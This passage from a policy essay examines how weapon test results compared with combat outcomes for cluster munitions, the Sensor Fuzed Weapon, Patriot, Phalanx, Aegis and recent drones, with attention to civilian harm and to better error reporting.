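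Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, campaigns against cluster munitions and argues in its *Notice of Re-release* that no bomblet can achieve a 1 per cent failure rate in combat. Evidence from three sites cannot establish so broad a claim. The study itself is hard to dismiss as campaigning, however, because the chief scientist of Norway's defence research institute co-wrote it.

Because the ground on the Norwegian range was hard, the test also provided little evidence about the bomblets' backup mechanism. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 bomblets exploded on impact, so the backup had to act only 35 times, and it failed nine times. A failure rate of one in four would matter much more on soft ground, where more bomblets depend on the backup. Tests of the searching munition could have the same problem. If its classifier never mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank in 300 trials,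 those trials provide no evidence about whether its separate check for unfamiliar objects would catch such a mistake.

Test results also depend on what counts as a failure. Some manufacturers and governments count only "hazardous" duds, meaning those whose fuze has armed. Only nine of the 104 Norwegian duds had armed, so the failure rate was 1.11 per cent counting all duds but 0.10 per cent counting only hazardous ones. Engineers then put 93 of the unarmed duds in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, and 18 exploded.

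A low dud rate in tests can change how soldiers use a weapon. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch's finding that the promise of few duds had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85. If so, the outcome was worse than it would have been without the test result.

### The Sensor Fuzed Weapon in Iraq and Yemen

The American Sensor Fuzed Weapon is much closer to the searching munition because it selects which vehicles to hit, although the aircrew chooses where to drop it. Jenzen-Jones describes it in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (2021) as a bomb that releases ten canisters on parachutes. Each canister throws out four spinning warheads. A warhead scans the ground with infrared and laser sensors and fires a metal slug at an object that matches its target profile. If it finds nothing, it should destroy itself after about eight seconds.

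DOT&E's *Sensor Fuzed Weapon (SFW)*, which covers the programme's work in 1998, says early tests found the original version effective only when aircraft dropped it from low altitude. Some bombs opened too early, though no more often than the stated reliability of their fuze allowed. The air force planned upgrades to cope with countermeasures and cooler vehicles. A later report with the same title records that the upgraded version met all its requirements in the 2002 financial year. In February 2004, testers dropped one bomb with a modified parachute delay on the target array used in the operational test, and it exceeded the required average number of kills per target.

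Neither report gives a rate of attacks on civilian vehicles. This is a serious omission because the weapon is meant to hit support vehicles as well as tanks, and an army lorry can look very like a civilian one. Jenzen-Jones notes that older weapons of this general type have only a limited ability to tell military from civilian vehicles.

The public promise was a limit on duds. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon office that handles arms sales, named this weapon in its *Guidance on the Sale of Cluster Munitions* (2011) as the only cluster munition that met the legal standard for export. The standard allowed no more than 1 per cent of the warheads to remain unexploded "after arming", across the range of places where armies were meant to use the weapon. Buyers also had to agree not to use it where they knew civilians were present.

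American bombers first used the guided version in combat on 1 April 2003, when they dropped six on an Iraqi tank column, according to AFP's *US drops new hi-tech cluster bomb in Iraq* (2003). That month aircraft also dropped 16 on Iraqi forces along a ridge on the way to Kirkuk. The airman who called for them said they destroyed more than the same number of ordinary or guided bombs could have. His account comes from the manufacturer and contains no count of vehicles hit or missed. Human Rights Watch reports multiple failures in Iraq, also without numbers. This evidence is too limited to confirm or contradict the tests.

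More evidence comes from Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition began bombing Houthi forces in 2015. Human Rights Watch (2016) documented at least six airstrikes with the weapon and found no armoured vehicles at any of the sites. After three of the strikes, canisters lay on the ground with warheads still attached. At the port of al-Hayma, witnesses told Human Rights Watch that the wind had blown the parachutes towards a fishing village 1.5 kilometres away. Warheads exploded at several homes, and doctors had to amputate a woman's lower leg. The coalition's spokesman admitted that it had used the weapon once, in another province, and said this had been "against vehicles".

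The warheads that hit houses may have self-destructed as designed after the wind carried them over the village, so these strikes can't be used to judge how well the sensors distinguish one vehicle from another. They do show that a weapon can hurt civilians without mistaking anything for a tank. A test against an array of vehicles on a calm day would not reveal that danger.

The share of warheads that failed to explode in Yemen seems higher than the promised 1 per cent. A guard at a fort in Sanhan reported at least 20 unexploded warheads. At a 1 per cent failure rate, that many duds would take about 2,000 warheads, or 50 bombs, but a photographer later found 11 canisters there, just over one bomb's load. The weapon may still have met the legal standard. Jenzen-Jones explains that a warhead arms only after its canister has spun up and released it, so one that is stuck to its canister never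 arms and may not count towards the 1 per cent, even though it leaves an explosive charge in the village.

### Patriot in 2003

The American Patriot system fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and its crews engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. A task force of Pentagon advisers judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful (Defense Science Board, *Patriot System Performance*, 2005).

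Fox News reported that Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, killing three crew members. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

The task force found that Patriot had classified two friendly aircraft as attacking missiles, one as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. A British military inquiry into the loss of one of them, a British Tornado, found that Patriot's criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles were very broad. Engineers had based them on the many types in use around the world, not on those Iraq was likely to have. The software may therefore have worked as specified and still endangered the returning Tornado.

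As a second safeguard, friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio signal so that air defences can recognise them. This equipment should have caught the mistakes, but the Defense Science Board reported that it performed very poorly in Iraq, which was "not exactly a surprise" because it had done so in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it.

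The way crews used Patriot made these faults more dangerous. The system ran largely automatically, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. That makes sense during a heavy missile attack, when people react too slowly, but in 30 days the crews faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Batteries also had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters, so a crew that doubted the software had little other information to check it against.

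Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. If testers had flown 300 friendly aircraft past a system with that error rate, they would have had a 98.5 per cent chance of seeing no mistake. To show at 95 per cent confidence that the rate was no higher, they would have needed more than 60,000 flights without a mistake. These estimates are rough because some flights passed several batteries and others passed none. Despite the low error rate, two of the 11 targets in these engagements, or 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft, because real targets were so rare. The other nine were missiles.

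The task force recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. This would probably have helped in 2003, but a crew that checks each target for longer will stop fewer missiles in a heavy attack. No single setting is best for both situations, so a commander needs test results for the mix of friendly and enemy aircraft likely that day.

### Phalanx and Aegis

The US Navy began installing Phalanx, a radar-guided defensive gun, on its ships around 1980. In automatic mode, it fires at objects that approach the ship fast enough and on a threatening course. Commanders have good grounds for predicting what it will do because engineers can list what triggers it, its range is short, and the sea around a warship is usually fairly empty. Crews can also practise against similar targets year after year. Most of the evidence about how it behaves comes from these exercises,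 not combat.

Accidents have still happened. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of chaff that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse an incoming missile, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

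In both cases friendly forces were inside the gun's range. A captain can reduce that risk by keeping friendly ships and aircraft away while the gun is in automatic mode, or by switching that mode off, and establishing such a rule doesn't require thousands of trials.

The Aegis system links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and can also fire automatically. In its worst accident, a person made the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. The recorded data showed the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship.

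Tests of the *Vincennes*'s radar alone would have predicted its performance that day quite well, but could not have predicted the crew's actions. The designers of Aegis had prepared mainly for mass Soviet missile attacks on the open ocean, while the *Vincennes* was fighting small boats in a narrow waterway beneath a civilian air route. The navy's long experience with Aegis was least useful there, because the setting had changed and the crew had only minutes to interpret what they saw.

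### Drone boats and drones since 2025

Most public evidence about newer systems comes from press reports and claims. In August 2025 Reuters described a US Navy trial off California in which one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In November the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets. Anduril replied that failures are a normal part of development.

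That reply is reasonable for the navy's trial, since trials are meant to find such faults before a war. It is less reassuring for drones that soldiers had already taken to the front. Neither story includes a full count of attempts, so neither gives a failure rate. The stories also don't show whether such a machine would attack the wrong vehicle.

In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote that autonomous navigation had raised the share of Ukraine's drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. In many of these AI-guided drones, an operator chooses the target and software steers the last stretch, when jamming may cut the radio link. The hit rate for such a drone measures steering accuracy. It does not show what the drones that miss their target hit instead, and even at the 80 per cent rate a fifth of them miss.

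The success rate also depends on which missions are counted. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone team in Ukraine, wrote that 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The share fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions that the team had to turn down because of weather, faults or jamming. People flew those drones throughout, so his figures can't be used to test Bondar's claim. But they show that a claim of 80 per cent means little unless readers know which missions were counted.

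Fully autonomous attacks are even harder to document. In 2021, United Nations experts reported that drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, had "hunted down" retreating forces in Libya the year before. They said the weapons were programmed to attack without a data link, but did not establish that one had chosen its own target or killed anyone. The evidence on weapons used in the wars of 2026, such as Russia's V2U, still consists of unconfirmed reports. Nobody appears to have published a count of the correct and incorrect targets that such a weapon selected by itself.

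### Combat as the test

In combat, the enemy is really trying to defeat the weapon, and a long war can provide thousands of encounters in settings no tester would have thought to build. These are great advantages over a test range, so it seems natural to field a weapon early and treat its first months in combat as the rest of its testing.

Test predictions can be compared with what happened in combat only if somebody records the results. *Munitions System Reliability*, a 2005 report by a Pentagon task force under the retired general Kenneth Israel, found that the United States had no comprehensive way to establish how often its munitions failed in combat. The available data were inconsistent and largely anecdotal, and routine checks of stored munitions usually took place in ideal conditions, such as on hard desert soil. The task force wanted a shared database of the type, quantity and location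 of every munition fired. It also pointed out that when faulty recognition software picks the wrong target, it can affect the mission in much the same way as a faulty fuze.

Experts can disagree about how well a weapon worked in combat even after studying it closely. The US Army concluded that Patriot had succeeded against more than 70 per cent of the Iraqi missiles it engaged over Saudi Arabia in 1991, and more than 40 per cent over Israel. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. Two scientists at MIT also challenged the army's figures. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) was still reviewing the argument eight years after the war. There will usually be much less evidence when a munition strikes a bus far behind enemy lines than there was for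 these interceptions, which happened above cities and in front of television cameras.

Suppose a type of munition wrongly attacks one in 20 of the civilian vehicles it encounters, and its owners learn of only one in ten of those attacks. On average, the munitions will have encountered 200 civilian vehicles and attacked ten of them by the time the owners learn of one. Unless the munitions transmit what they see, nobody will know how many civilian vehicles they encountered.

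Getting the information this way would harm people in those ten vehicles, none of whom agreed to take part in a test. Soldiers do learn from the first use of every weapon, and keeping an accurate weapon out of a war may also lead to civilian deaths. These are good reasons to collect combat data carefully, but they don't justify using combat to answer a question that testers could have answered on a range with empty vehicles.

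Armies can get much of the realism of combat at far less risk to civilians by running the munition's target-selection software on piloted reconnaissance drones over the front and recording what it would have attacked. Analysts could then check those choices against the video. This would expose the software to real traffic, camouflage and weather, and let analysts count the vehicles it did not select. They would sometimes misjudge a blurred vehicle, and an enemy might behave differently once the software could fire. Even so, 3,000 such encounters would be far better evidence than 300 passes over a desert track.

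Governments can also make buyers report what happens. After cluster munitions were used in Yemen, the United States suspended deliveries of them to Saudi Arabia, and the manufacturer of the Sensor Fuzed Weapon announced that it would stop making the weapon, according to The Monitor's *United States*. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Revision of the Mandatory Note for Sales of Cluster Munitions* added reporting duties for future buyers. These could help, but an army has little incentive to report accurately that it bombed a fishing village.

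### A lopsided public record

Tests seem to have been a better guide to whether equipment would work than to whom it would harm. Patriot hit the missiles it was supposed to hit, and Aegis tracked the airliner correctly. Even mechanical test results should not be relied on too heavily, since the M85's failure rate rose about tenfold with different guns, older stock and different ground. Phalanx, which has the narrowest task, is arguably the most predictable of these systems.

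Four or five weapons are too few to support a general rule, and these are not a representative sample. A weapon that performs as its tests predicted rarely leads to an inquiry, a lawsuit or a report by Human Rights Watch, so the public cases make testing look worse than it is. Similarly, Kenneth Israel's task force noticed that a few duds in a town can give a munition a bad reputation, while large numbers in empty country may go unnoticed.

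Unrecorded wrong strikes bias the record the other way. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and secrecy makes it hard to find out. The full Patriot report and an annex to the task force's report on munitions are classified. King and colleagues praise Norway for publishing its M85 results and warn that few other countries are likely to do the same.

Before troops receive a weapon, officials with access to the secret data could write down how often they expect it to attack the wrong target in stated conditions, then compare that rate with what the troops find. After doing this for ten or twenty weapons, they would know roughly how much to trust the error rate from a test, and whether to double it or multiply it by ten before giving it to a commander.
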